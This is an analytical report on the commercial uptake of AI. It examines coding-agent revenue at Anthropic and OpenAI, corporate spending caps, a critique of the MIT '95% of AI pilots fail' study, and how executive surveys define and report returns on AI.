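| Cursor | May 2026 | About $4 billion | Sacra |
| Codex | Start of 2026 | About 0.6 million weekly users | Huxiu |
| Codex | June 2026 | Over 5 million | OpenAI |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | Mid-July 2026 | Over 8 million | 董 |
| Codex and related agents | August 2026 | About 20 million | DoNews |

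The Codex numbers are a poor guide to revenue. In July, OpenAI changed what it was counting, and it attracted users with free allowances and repeated resets of usage limits. A person who tries the agent once in a week also counts the same as an engineer who runs it all day.

Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February 2026 and, if TickerTrends is right, about 22% at the end of July. So it contributed only just under a quarter of the roughly $51 billion that the run-rate gained between those dates. The estimate of over 70% for coding therefore depends heavily on spending that reaches the model companies by other routes, such as Cursor and firms' own tools.

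That spending is real but hard to measure. Willison cites a VentureBeat report from August 2025 in which unnamed sources attributed $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion a year in revenue to Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A month later, Anthropic's Economic Index report found that businesses connecting directly to its models used them heavily for coding. So coding was probably the largest use, but "over 70%" is one firm's estimate. Adding Cursor's revenue to the model companies' would also count some money twice, since Cursor pays them for the models it resells.

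### Whether agents crossed a threshold in late 2025

The acceleration of 2026 may have started because AI crossed a threshold of usefulness, which You and Bye place around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare it with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's growth surged and then slowed. Based on his own experience, Willison also thinks the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2025 made agents reliable enough for useful work.

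If they are right, growth should have sped up soon after November, led by coding products. Claude Code had already passed a run-rate of $1 billion by December, presumably earned almost entirely with earlier models, so Opus 4.5 did not create the market. But the run-rate more than doubled in the first six weeks of 2026. Anthropic reported that weekly users also doubled in that time, and cited an analysis in which Claude Code's share of all public commits (saved changes to code) on the code-hosting site GitHub doubled in a month to 4%. Anthropic's recognised revenue grew by about 50% in the last quarter of 2025 and by about 130% in the first quarter of 2026.

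The timing fits, but Anthropic also changed its prices at about the same time. Its Enterprise plan had included enough use for a typical working day. Willison found that the plan had switched to charging $20 per seat plus the list price of every token, a change Anthropic's spokesperson dated to November 2025. Existing customers moved to the new terms when they renewed. OpenAI made a similar switch in April 2026, and both companies released more expensive models that month. A customer with heavy users could therefore have seen its bill multiply even if its use of agents stayed the same.

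New prices can't explain why the number of users and Claude Code's share of public code both doubled, but they could explain much of the revenue growth that followed in the spring. So agents probably became much more useful in late 2025, but revenue growth overstates the improvement. Codex's growth is similarly hard to interpret because better technology and easier access arrived together twice. Growth took off after February 2026, when OpenAI released a better coding model and a desktop app in quick succession, and jumped again in July, when the company released a new model and reorganised its apps on the same day.

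The growth that followed looks more like a spurt than a lasting change of pace. According to DoNews, Claude Code's run-rate rose about 2.4-fold between mid-February and the end of March, and by about two-thirds in April. It then took until June to grow another 40%, and was nearly flat through July. DoNews attributes the slowdown to a limited supply of programmers, the easiest customers to win over. That can't be the whole explanation, because Codex grew 21% in the four weeks to 10 August, according to TickerTrends, while Claude Code grew 5%. Some of the demand had moved to Codex, as you would expect from Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's weak summer.

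### Why software came first

Coding agents brought in so much revenue in large part because their work is often quick and cheap to check. Suppose an agent changes how an online shop calculates sales tax. The shop's engineers already have several hundred automatic tests, which run in a minute and cost almost nothing. If the change breaks the refund page, a test fails, and the agent reads the error and tries again without taking up anyone's time. Now suppose an agent drafts an indemnity clause for a supply contract. No automatic test can show whether the clause would hold up in court, so a senior lawyer has to read it. If reading it properly takes an hour, the agent has saved only the time of writing the first draft.

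Software is also text, which language models can read and write, and programmers do most of their work through commands that an agent can type too. If an agent makes a mistake, programmers can easily restore an old version of the code. An accountant's work, by contrast, may be spread over a spreadsheet, a tax portal, a scanned invoice and a phone call to a client, and an agent needs access to each.

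Unlike most customers, programmers can also connect an agent to their own systems without waiting for a vendor or an IT department. Anthropic credits much of Claude's spread to developers who started using it themselves and then persuaded their employers, according to Wallstreetcn's description of the company's prospectus. The company thinks employers believe these developers because they understand how systems work. This helped Anthropic grow without a large sales force, but that distribution advantage has little to do with how capable the models are.

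### Spending outside software by late 2026

Use of coding agents outside software development was growing fast by 2026, though from a small base. According to OpenAI, about 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users in June were not developers, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. They mainly made reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) covers a company paper that reported 137-fold growth in use by non-developers. All of these numbers come from OpenAI, and 137-fold growth usually means there was almost no use at the start.

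Anthropic's equivalent product is Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that it previewed in January 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the prospectus as stating that adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point." But Anthropic's run-rate had grown from about $1 billion when it previewed Claude Code to about $9 billion when it previewed Cowork, so it had many more customers to offer Cowork to.

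Spending had not risen to the same degree. Nine months after Cowork appeared, Enterprise users without Claude Code averaged under $75 a month. The coding estimate by Huang and colleagues implies something similar for both companies. They attribute 40% of OpenAI's revenue to consumers, which would be roughly 15% of the two companies' combined revenue. If coding accounts for another 70%, and few of those consumers are paying for coding, all other business uses together account for at most about 15%.

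Finance was among the slow adopters. Huang and colleagues talked to staff at asset managers, regional banks and car-finance firms in mid-2026 and found that most could use only the AI tools in Microsoft's office software, and spent so little that their employers hadn't set limits. Evidence on law and customer support is thinner. Cowork includes open-source add-ons for legal, finance and sales work, and some Codex users draft contracts, but neither fact measures spending. SemiAnalysis expects cybersecurity and then general office work to repeat what happened in coding. By late 2026 that was still a forecast, at least for office work, where the number of users had grown much more visibly than spending.

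### Companies that capped their use

Early in 2026, some large companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible. At Meta, an employee built a ranking of the heaviest users, and people competed for places on it by leaving agents to do hours of pointless research. Huang and colleagues report that Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some of AI companies' revenue that spring therefore came from work that nobody wanted.

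Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, with exceptions on request. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in an interview transcribed by Willison that Claude Code accounted for 25% of the company's code commits, but that he could not yet link that to more useful features for customers. Willison thinks Uber ran over budget because it set the budget in 2025 and the tools only became good that November.

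Most of the 50 or more companies that SemiAnalysis spoke to had a hard cap on spending, but the amounts varied widely. A large American aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month per employee, which some heavy users spent in four days. A pharmaceutical company allowed $500, while Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. One cybersecurity firm set guidelines of $800 for junior staff and up to $4,000 for senior staff, and had a manager talk to anyone who went over. Companies also saved money by changing models. A travel-technology firm with 800 engineers made Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet the default instead of the more expensive Opus.

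Other organisations had reduced their use of Claude Code because of its cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licences for some of its engineers, partly to save money and partly to move them to its own agent. The least reliable account is in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), where a consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue at the time, and more than twice what SemiAnalysis's estimates imply for Meta.

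A cap only reduces revenue if people reach it, and at many of the companies SemiAnalysis spoke to, most employees used far less than theirs allowed. The firm concluded in June that budgets posed no material risk for the rest of the year, and expected both companies to keep adding revenue from direct model use at the same monthly pace. But Anthropic's total run-rate, which had grown by about $9 billion a month between May and July, grew by only about $3 billion a month in August and September. Caps may have contributed to the slowdown, as may the move to Codex and cheaper models. Anthropic says in the prospectus that customers' costs per task were about 40% lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. A team that switches to Opus 5.5 therefore has to delegate two-thirds more work for Anthropic to earn the same amount from it.

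## The MIT report: the interviews behind the 95 percent figure

Companies that capped their engineers' use of coding agents in 2026 had more demand for AI than they had budgeted for. A year earlier, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally et al., July 2025), one of the most widely quoted studies of AI in business, described companies that had bought or built AI tools their staff didn't want. It reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" but didn't show how it arrived at that figure. The closest match in its data is a chart about specialised AI tools. The most natural reading of that chart is that about a quarter of the organisations that piloted such a tool succeeded with it.

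### How the authors gathered their evidence

Between January and June 2025, the authors interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They did not name the organisations or the conferences. None of these groups is a random sample. Companies tend to announce projects they are proud of, and executives who agree to an interview about AI may be unusually keen on it or frustrated with it. The authors acknowledged that their sample could be biased towards either more experimental or more cautious companies.

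The MIT researchers published their interview questions. They asked executives how many generative AI pilots they had launched since January 2024, how many of those were now deployed at scale, and whether they had seen a measurable return from any deployment. The answers would settle most of the arguments about the 95%, because they would give one failure rate for pilots and another for organisations. The researchers published no totals for any of the three questions. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, found this suspicious. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, Werbach (2025) wrote that if 95% of executives had reported zero return, he would have expected the researchers to say so.

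The authors also defined success in two ways. In the appendix, a project succeeds if the company deploys it beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. A note to the chart showing the 5% figure is stricter and requires a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. If an insurer used an AI tool on every claim and measured a 2% reduction in processing time, the project would meet the appendix's definition but probably not the note's.

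The MIT report measured financial returns six months after each pilot, so a pilot had to end by about December 2024 to have a result by June 2025. Those pilots therefore ran on models from 2024 or earlier, before Anthropic had released even a preview of Claude Code.

Six months was also a short time for large companies. The authors reported that the fastest mid-sized companies took an average of 90 days to get from pilot to full implementation, while companies with over $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer. A large company on a normal schedule could count as a failure because the authors asked too early. They found that large companies had the lowest success rate, but a short window would produce that result even if the projects were going well. *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (2025) emphasizes this limitation, which the authors also listed, acknowledging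 that they might have understated success for slower projects.

### Where the 95% comes from

The most likely source of the 95% is a chart showing how many organisations reached each of three stages in adopting AI. The chart separates general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from specialised tools, which a company buys or builds to do a particular job with AI, such as checking contracts. The last row is the third row divided by the second.

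| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Successes as a share of those that piloted | 80% | 25% |

If every percentage in the first three rows is a share of all organisations, then out of every 100, 40 never looked into a specialised tool, 40 looked into one but ran no pilot, 15 ran a pilot without success, and five succeeded. The 95% is the sum of 40, 40 and 15, so most of the organisations it includes never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that did, five succeeded, or 25%. Wiblin made this calculation in his critique of the study. The industry analyst Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, compared the 95% to a failure rate for drivers that includes people who have no car.

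Raynovich also pointed out that the MIT report doesn't explain whether the 5% is a share of all organisations or only of those that ran a pilot. If it is the latter, only 1% of all organisations succeeded, which is half an organisation out of the 52 in the interviews. The report's summary also gives the 60%, 20% and 5% in a single sentence about organisations. The better reading is therefore that 5% of all organisations succeeded, or 25% of those that ran a pilot. However, the report contradicts this reading by stating that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were producing millions in value.

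Chatbots did much better. Four-fifths of the organisations that piloted one deployed it (the authors say about 83%, presumably from unrounded numbers). But the authors applied the strict definition of success only to specialised tools. For chatbots, they wrote that nearly 40% of organisations "report deployment", and they gave the same figure for companies that had bought a subscription. A company that saw no change in productivity or profit would probably count as a success if it had bought ChatGPT accounts, but it would count as a failure if it had used a contract-checking tool. The definitions may therefore explain some of the gap between 40% and 5%, but outsiders can't tell how much.

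Even if the 95% figure were sound, it would not mean "zero return". Werbach noted that a tool can earn something without having a marked and sustained effect, and the trade site BigDATAwire made the same objection. An organisation with no successful specialised tool could also be benefiting from chatbots. The MIT report sets chatbots aside, saying that they mainly make individuals more productive and do little for profit, but it gives no measurements to support that.

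### From "zero return" to "95% of pilots fail"

The headline on Estrada's Fortune article of 18 August was that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The authors had already switched from organisations to pilots in their summary. They also wrote of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", which she quoted. But she introduced a new standard when she wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth. The authors' definition had also allowed for cost savings and higher productivity.

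Estrada gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, between two and three times the real numbers. Kahn repeated these inflated figures three days later. In between, *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025), also in Fortune, gave the correct ones. Few reporters could have checked, because the report was hard to get. NANDA's website offered a form to fill in instead of the document. Werbach filled it in, received nothing, and eventually found a copy of the report attached to someone else's LinkedIn post.

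The claim kept changing as it spread. Semafor's *AI fails to bring businesses returns, report says* (2025) described the 300 public projects as 300 organisations. *MIT report says 95% of AI implementations don't increase profits*, by the technology reporter Sims, said that almost no AI start-ups had achieved measurable gains. Challapally had told Estrada nearly the opposite, that some young start-ups had gone from zero to $20 million of revenue in a year.

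| Source | 95% of what | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, chart | All organisations | A specialised tool with a marked and sustained effect |
| Challapally and colleagues, summary | Organisations | Any return |
| Challapally and colleagues, next sentence | Integrated AI pilots | Millions in value |
| Estrada | AI pilot programmes | Rapid revenue growth |
| Semafor | More than 300 organisations | Any financial return |
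| Sims | AI start-ups ("almost no" start-ups succeeded) | Measurable gains |

Only the chart's version of the 95 percent figure has published data behind it. It is also the least discouraging version, because it includes organisations that never tried a specialised tool and so have not learned whether it works.

### Staff who used chatbots on their own

At over 90% of the companies surveyed, workers reported regularly using personal AI tools for their jobs, a finding that far fewer people repeated than the 95 percent figure. Only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. The authors called this the "shadow AI economy". Many of these workers used a chatbot several times a day, often without their IT department's knowledge, while their company's official project was stalled at the pilot stage.

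The 90% figure needs as much caution as the 95%. It is the share of companies where workers reported such use, which could be much higher than the share of workers who do it. The report's own chart mislabels it as the share of employees who use language models regularly. Elsewhere, the report puts personal use at over 40% of knowledge workers, without citing a source. The respondents had also agreed to talk to researchers about AI, so they probably used it more than their colleagues did.

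A corporate lawyer interviewed for the report said her firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised tool for analysing contracts, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting. The specialised tool gave her rigid summaries, while she could steer ChatGPT until she had what she wanted. The vendor claimed that its tool ran on the same underlying technology. If so, the problem was the software around the model, and the firm's disappointment should not count as evidence against the model itself. But the lawyer would not rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it forgot what her clients preferred and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. Better software around the model could only partly fix that, because the models of the time did not learn from her edits.

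The authors wrote that employees' private use of AI often gave a better return than official projects, again without figures. This is in tension with their claim that chatbots do little for profit. Wiblin disputed that claim, arguing that a competent company whose staff are individually more productive can sell more or hire fewer people. It can, but an employee who hides her chatbot use from her employer may also keep the time it saves her, leaving the employer with no measurable gain. The AI company still receives her subscription fee and records it as consumer revenue.

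### What the authors thought went wrong

Challapally and colleagues blamed the "learning gap" rather than model quality, but their survey of obstacles only partly supports this. They asked executives and users at the 52 organisations to rate from 1 to 10 how often common obstacles came up. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, and concern about the quality of the model's output came second. Wiblin takes the top answer to mean that pilots mostly stalled for an ordinary organisational reason. Challapally and colleagues discounted the concern about quality because the same people were happy with ChatGPT in private, and concluded that the complaints must reflect how companies had built AI into their systems.

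The report's better evidence is about which work people would hand over to AI. For quick tasks such as emails and summaries, 70% preferred AI to a junior colleague, but 90% preferred a person for work that lasted weeks or involved managing clients. About two-thirds of executives wanted tools that learn from feedback, and nearly as many wanted tools that retain context. One buyer complained that a tool was useful for a week and then kept making the same mistakes.

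The MIT report concludes from this that memory and adaptability, not intelligence, determine which work people give to AI and which they give to other people. But its questions can't distinguish a lack of memory or adaptability from a lack of intelligence. Someone might prefer a colleague for a three-week project because the AI forgets, or because the AI of early 2025 couldn't have finished the project even with a perfect memory. The difference matters to a forecaster because a company could fix the AI's memory without making it capable of finishing the project.

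The authors did find successful tools, which summarised and routed phone calls, processed contracts and forms, or wrote code for repetitive engineering tasks. The success with code fits the growth of coding agents over the following year. Some companies saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing, and some cut their spending on creative agencies by 30%. The authors thought companies were neglecting such back-office work in favour of sales and marketing. But to estimate budgets, they asked executives to divide an imaginary $100, and they gave the share for sales and marketing as 50% in some places in the report and 70% in another. Estrada reported the result as a share of actual budgets.

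The MIT report also advised companies to buy AI tools rather than build their own. According to the report, about 67% of tools developed with an outside vendor reached deployment, compared with 33% of those built in-house. Estrada misread the 33% and wrote that in-house tools succeeded only one-third as often as vendor-developed ones, which would be about 22%, and Kahn repeated her mistake.

The 67% and 33% are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. If bought tools succeeded 67% of the time and built ones 33%, the overall success rate must lie between the two. Yet the chart implies 25% for organisations that ran a pilot, and the summary gives 5% for pilots. A looser definition of success might explain the difference. Or the two numbers may be shares of all successes rather than success rates. In one table the authors labelled them as percentages of deployments, and they add up to almost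 exactly 100%. The authors also admitted that they had no precise count of the projects companies had attempted, which they would need to calculate a success rate. If three of the 52 organisations succeeded, two with bought tools and one with its own, the shares would be 67% and 33%.

That is a guess, but it shows how little evidence the advice may rest on. The MIT report also cautions that companies that choose to buy may differ, in ways that affect their success, from those that choose to build.

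### A small sample and an interested author

Wiblin thinks the 5% probably represents two or three companies, since it seems to come from the 52 interviews alone. If three of the 52 organisations succeeded and the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1% to 16%. The report mentions calculating confidence intervals "where applicable" but does not give one for this number.

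The 25% that critics prefer is even less certain. Wiblin called it impressive, given the strict definition of success and the weak models of 2024, but it rests on only about ten organisations, 20% of the 52. If three of those ten succeeded, the interval would run from about 7% to 65%, so specialised tools could mostly work or almost never work. The interviews do support the rougher claim that, in early 2025, chatbots had spread much further than specialised tools, and few organisations could point to a specialised tool that had made a large difference. Werbach cautioned that the study's failure to show that most deployments fail does not mean that they succeed.

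Some of the criticism went too far the other way. Raynovich argued that 95% of companies could not be failing because his firm's database held more than 130 cases of success, many at very large companies. But the database collects successes, as he conceded, and that many successes are consistent with a 95% failure rate, since 5% of the world's companies is far more than 130. He also objected to the report's score of zero for the energy industry, which he took to mean that it had found no gains there. The score measured disruption, such as changes in market share and new business models, and an oil company can save money with AI without disrupting its industry.

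The objection about the authors' interests is harder to dismiss. Project NANDA develops protocols that let AI agents from different companies find one another and work together. Its report concluded that AI tools fail because they don't remember or learn, that agents solve this, and that frameworks including NANDA would help decide which vendors succeed. According to Wiblin, all four authors work on AI agents. Two are at MIT, one manages products at Microsoft and one founded a start-up. The only reviewer they listed, Pradyumna Chari, is one of the four.

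They also urged companies to act quickly and predicted that within about 18 months several would be tied to vendors they could hardly leave. That has not happened, at least in coding. By the summer of 2026, demand was moving from Claude Code to Codex within weeks, and many of Anthropic's customers could leave with little or no notice.

Kahn raised the same conflict of interest in August 2025 but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. Wiblin thinks the authors sincerely believe in their technology and are probably right that it would help businesses. Their interest matters because so much of the study depended on their judgment, including what counted as success and how to sort the interview answers into themes. They also defined agentic AI as AI with lasting memory and the ability to learn, so by definition it fixes a lack of memory and learning. Their only evidence of how it performs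 in real companies was a few early experiments, for which they gave no results.

MIT has distanced itself from the report. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, who runs its media relations, wrote that MIT researchers had taken part but that the work was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed. Werbach had called on NANDA to release its full data or retract the report, and NANDA has apparently done neither.

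### The market reaction and the claim's second year

Estrada's article appeared on a Monday morning. The next day the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 1.4%. Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir fell 9.4%, according to Nusca (2025), in *Just don't call it an AI bubble*. The selling spread to Asia, where the technology investor SoftBank lost more than 7%. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, wrote that the report appeared to have partly triggered the selling.

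Investors had many other reasons to sell. Besides Altman's remark about a bubble, Axios' *MIT study on AI profits rattles tech investors* (2025) listed an upcoming speech by the chair of the Federal Reserve, a season when shares are often volatile, and a long rally that had left prices high. The fall was the Nasdaq's largest in only three weeks, so it was not rare. Kahn noted that earlier surveys with similar findings had not affected share prices. In any case, a fall in share prices is not evidence that the report's findings were right.

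People were still citing the claim more than a year after the sell-off. In July 2026, James (2026) presented it as an MIT finding in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered* and blamed the people deploying AI, not the technology. Two months later, Zava (2026) wrote in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* that it was still influencing budget meetings. He had looked for an outdated but real measurement behind the number and could not reconstruct it. NANDA does not seem to have repeated the study with newer models, so later evidence on returns comes from other organisations' surveys, most of them much larger.

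## Larger surveys of executives on returns

In 2025 and 2026, consultancies, research firms and a business school asked thousands of executives whether their companies were benefiting from AI. The share reporting success ranged from 3% to 74%, mostly because the sponsors defined success differently. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each survey asked.

### What each sponsor asked

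Two years running, the consultancy McKinsey asked executives and employees whether AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a standard measure of operating profit. In *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), 39% of respondents said it had, and most of those put the contribution below 5% of EBIT. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 37% said so.

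PwC (2026) surveyed only chief executives, who should know their companies' results better than most employees. Over the previous 12 months, 30% said AI had increased their company's revenue, 26% said it had cut costs and 12% said it had done both, so 44% reported at least one benefit and 56% reported neither. But 22% said AI had raised their costs, and a company whose revenue rose slightly while its costs rose a lot would still count among the 44%.

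Deloitte (2026) surveyed leaders directly involved in their companies' AI projects, and 25% said AI was having a transformative effect. In the same survey, 25% of respondents said their companies had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production. That figure is a share of respondents, not the share of pilots that reached production. If the remaining companies had each moved 30% of their pilots into production, the average across companies would be above 32%.

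The lowest figure comes from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology. At a conference for HR managers in October 2026, Gartner announced that 97% of organisations could not achieve the cost savings they wanted "through productivity alone" (Gibson, 2026, *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI*). At the same conference a year earlier, it announced that one in five AI initiatives had a measurable return (Gartner, 2025) and, a day later, that 88% of HR leaders saw no significant business value from AI tools at their organisations (Gartner, 2025).

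Forrester, another research firm, surveyed about 1,500 people, and 15% reported that AI had raised their organisation's EBITDA, a measure of profit close to EBIT. S&P Global surveyed about 1,000 managers in North America and Europe and found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. Kahn had mistakenly described this result as 42% of pilots.

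*Accountable Acceleration* (Korst, Puntoni and Tambe, 2025), from the Wharton business school and the consultancy GBK Collective, has the most favourable result. It surveyed about 800 senior leaders at large American companies, and 74% reported a positive return on generative AI.

Most of these sponsors announce results without the full question, so the table gives the wording they used for the result.

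| Survey | Who answered | What counted as success | Share | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2026, via Gibson | No sample given | Achieved desired cost savings through productivity alone | 3% | Sells research and advice on technology |
| Gartner, 28 October 2025 | HR leaders | Realised significant business value from AI tools | 12% | As above |
| Forrester | About 1,500 people | Higher EBITDA | 15% | Sells research and advice on technology |
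| Gartner, 27 October 2025 | Counts initiatives, not companies | A measurable return | 20% | As above |
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders involved in AI | A transformative effect on the company | 25% | Sells AI consulting |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people of all ranks | Any contribution to EBIT | 37% | McKinsey sells AI consulting |
| Singla and colleagues | 1,993 people of all ranks | Any contribution to EBIT | 39% | As above |
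| PwC | 4,454 chief executives | Higher revenue or lower costs | 44% | Sells AI consulting |
| S&P Global | About 1,000 managers | Did not abandon most AI initiatives | 58% | Sells data and research |
| Korst and colleagues | About 800 leaders, large US companies | A positive return on generative AI | 74% | A business school, with a consultancy |

### Why the results run from 3% to 74%

Suppose an insurer with an EBIT of $50 million spends $1 million on an AI tool for handling claims. It hopes to save $3 million and saves $2 million. The savings are twice the cost, so its managers would report a positive return to Wharton, lower costs to PwC and a contribution to EBIT to McKinsey. But the insurer missed its target, so it is among Gartner's 97%. The net gain of $1 million is 2% of EBIT, which also falls short of McKinsey's stricter category of "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of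 EBIT to AI and call its value significant. Only about 6% of McKinsey's respondents qualified in either year.

Gartner's 3% is narrower still, because it covers savings "through productivity alone". A company that used AI to win new customers or replace an outside contractor might be satisfied with the result and still belong to the 97%. Press reports repeated the qualification but changed what the 3% had achieved. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) described these companies as having exceeded their cost-saving targets through productivity, although Gartner said only that they had achieved the savings they wanted. Two days later, Blake's *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds* (2026) widened the claim in its headline to returns in general. Neither article gave a sample size for the 3% figure. Both mention 297 heads of personnel,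 but those respondents answered a different question, about whether leaders agree on where AI creates value.

A success rate for projects can also be far below the success rate for companies. Take Gartner's one in five initiatives, and assume that a company runs six of them, each with an independent 20% chance of a measurable return:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

So the two published figures don't contradict each other, since four-fifths of AI projects could fail while three-quarters of companies still have a success to report. The match with Wharton's 74% is a coincidence, because the six projects are invented. Real projects at the same company also tend to succeed or fail together, and one success may not pay for five failures.

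McKinsey's surveys show how much the wording of a question can affect reported returns. In 2025, Singla and colleagues asked about the effect of individual uses of AI and combined the answers for each business function, such as marketing or manufacturing. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues asked about each function as a whole. The share reporting higher revenue from AI in marketing and sales fell from 67% to 37%, and the highest share reporting lower costs in any function fell from 56% to 41%. AI probably did not become that much less useful in marketing within a year, especially since the share reporting an effect on total profit barely changed. Executives can more easily name one campaign that AI improved than say that AI raised the whole department's revenue. McKinsey warns about the change in a note, but readers who miss the note could mistake the drop for a collapse in returns.

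All of these results are respondents' impressions, which none of the sponsors checked against company accounts. Many respondents would struggle to check them themselves. When Singla and colleagues asked how AI had affected profitability, 36% reported an improvement, 36% saw no effect and 26% did not know. In the 2026 survey, more than a quarter of those who described their own use of AI were middle managers or staff without managerial duties, who may never see the figures behind EBIT. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people in early 2026, and about 11% did not even know what their own function had spent on AI the year before.

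Executives' impressions could err in either direction. An executive who championed an AI project has a reason to call it a success, while one whose staff use AI to answer customers faster may report no effect because none shows up in the accounts. PwC's chief executives and McKinsey's mixed group gave fairly similar answers (44% and 37–39%) to fairly similar questions, which is some evidence that rank alone does not drive the results. The best-supported estimate is that about two in five executives report any financial benefit from AI, and closer to one in twenty report a large effect on the whole company's profit.

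### The advice that comes with the numbers

Nearly every sponsor sells help with AI, and a consultancy does best if AI pays off for some companies while most need advice to get there. The findings of McKinsey, PwC, Deloitte and Gartner all fit that pattern. Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) also invites readers to start an "Agentic Journey" with the firm. It drew its sample from organisations "on the leading edge of AI", so its 25% figure probably overstates the effect on companies in general.

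A vendor can also benefit from reporting low returns, because it can use disappointment with AI in general to sell its own product. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, reported that only 29% of organisations saw a significant return from generative AI and 23% from agents, according to Blake.

McKinsey's commercial interest matters more for the explanations than for the percentages. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. They recommend redesign, which McKinsey helps clients carry out. But only 92 respondents were high performers, and their success with AI could have led to the redesign, rather than the reverse. A software company whose first coding agent worked well has more reason to redesign its workflows around AI than a builder whose first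 AI tool was useless.

In Gartner's early 2026 survey, high performers reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. Gartner defines high performers partly as companies that regularly stop underperforming initiatives or move money away from them. If managers then report only on the projects they still run, the 81% figure leaves out the failures. TechInformed points out that Gartner did not define a positive return or show that the high performers' habits caused their results.

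In the same Gartner survey, 44% of leaders asked about IT were pursuing automated code generation, and 23% reported positive returns from it. If both are shares of the same group, only about half of those pursuing it reported positive returns, even though programming is the use of AI that brought in most of the AI companies' revenue. Gartner ran the survey between January and April 2026, when many companies had only just begun using the coding agents released in late 2025.

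### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The questions McKinsey repeats are the best way to track change, since most other comparisons are between answers to different questions. Its 2025 survey ran from late June to late July, and its 2026 survey ran from early May to early June, about half a year after coding agents apparently became much more useful.

| McKinsey question | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
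| Uses AI regularly in at least one function | 88% | 89% |
| Uses AI in three or more functions | 51% | 56% |
| Is scaling AI across the organisation (AI users only) | 38% | 44% |
| Is scaling AI agents, revenue of $1 billion or more | 27% | 40% |
| Is scaling AI agents, revenue below $1 billion | 22% | 22% |
| AI contributed something to EBIT | 39% | 37% |
| High performers | About 6% | About 6% |

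Companies used AI more deeply, especially large ones, but the share reporting any effect on profit did not rise. The fall from 39% to 37% is too small to distinguish from chance, which could move the difference by about three points either way in random samples of this size. McKinsey's weighting by country widens that margin. A real increase of five points or more would probably have shown up. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years as in the full sample, although they mention this check in a footnote to a different question.

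OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run-rate roughly quadrupled between the summer of 2025 and May 2026, so it is surprising that McKinsey's survey result stayed flat. The result is slow to change partly because the question is yes-or-no, so a bank that raised AI's contribution from 1% of EBIT to 4% counts the same in both years. Profits also take time to appear. A company that gave its engineers coding agents in February 2026 would have had only a few months of bills, and perhaps no new product to sell, by McKinsey's May survey.

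Executives' answers about AI's general importance changed much faster than their answers about profit. In Deloitte's survey, 25% reported a transformative effect, more than double the share a year earlier. Deloitte conducted both surveys before the coding agents of late 2025, so those agents can't have caused the increase. The meaning of "transformative" can also drift as executives hear the word more often. *State of Enterprise AI 2026*, a summary of Deloitte's findings, gives more specific answers: 66% reported productivity gains, 40% lower costs and 20% higher revenue.

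In August and September 2025, 54% of Deloitte's respondents expected to have at least 40% of their pilots in production within three to six months. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of companies scaling AI rose by only six points in about ten months. This suggests that executives underestimate how long deployment takes, but it does not prove the forecasts wrong, because the questions differ.

Gartner's negative findings, 88% in October 2025 and 97% in October 2026, don't establish a worsening trend, because the first figure was about significant value of any kind and the second about a savings target. S&P Global's abandonment rates are comparable, and they rose from 17% to 42%, but the data stop before the end of 2025. The increase may reflect worse results, but it could also have followed from more experimentation, since companies that started many cheap trials in 2024 would have had many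 to abandon by 2025.

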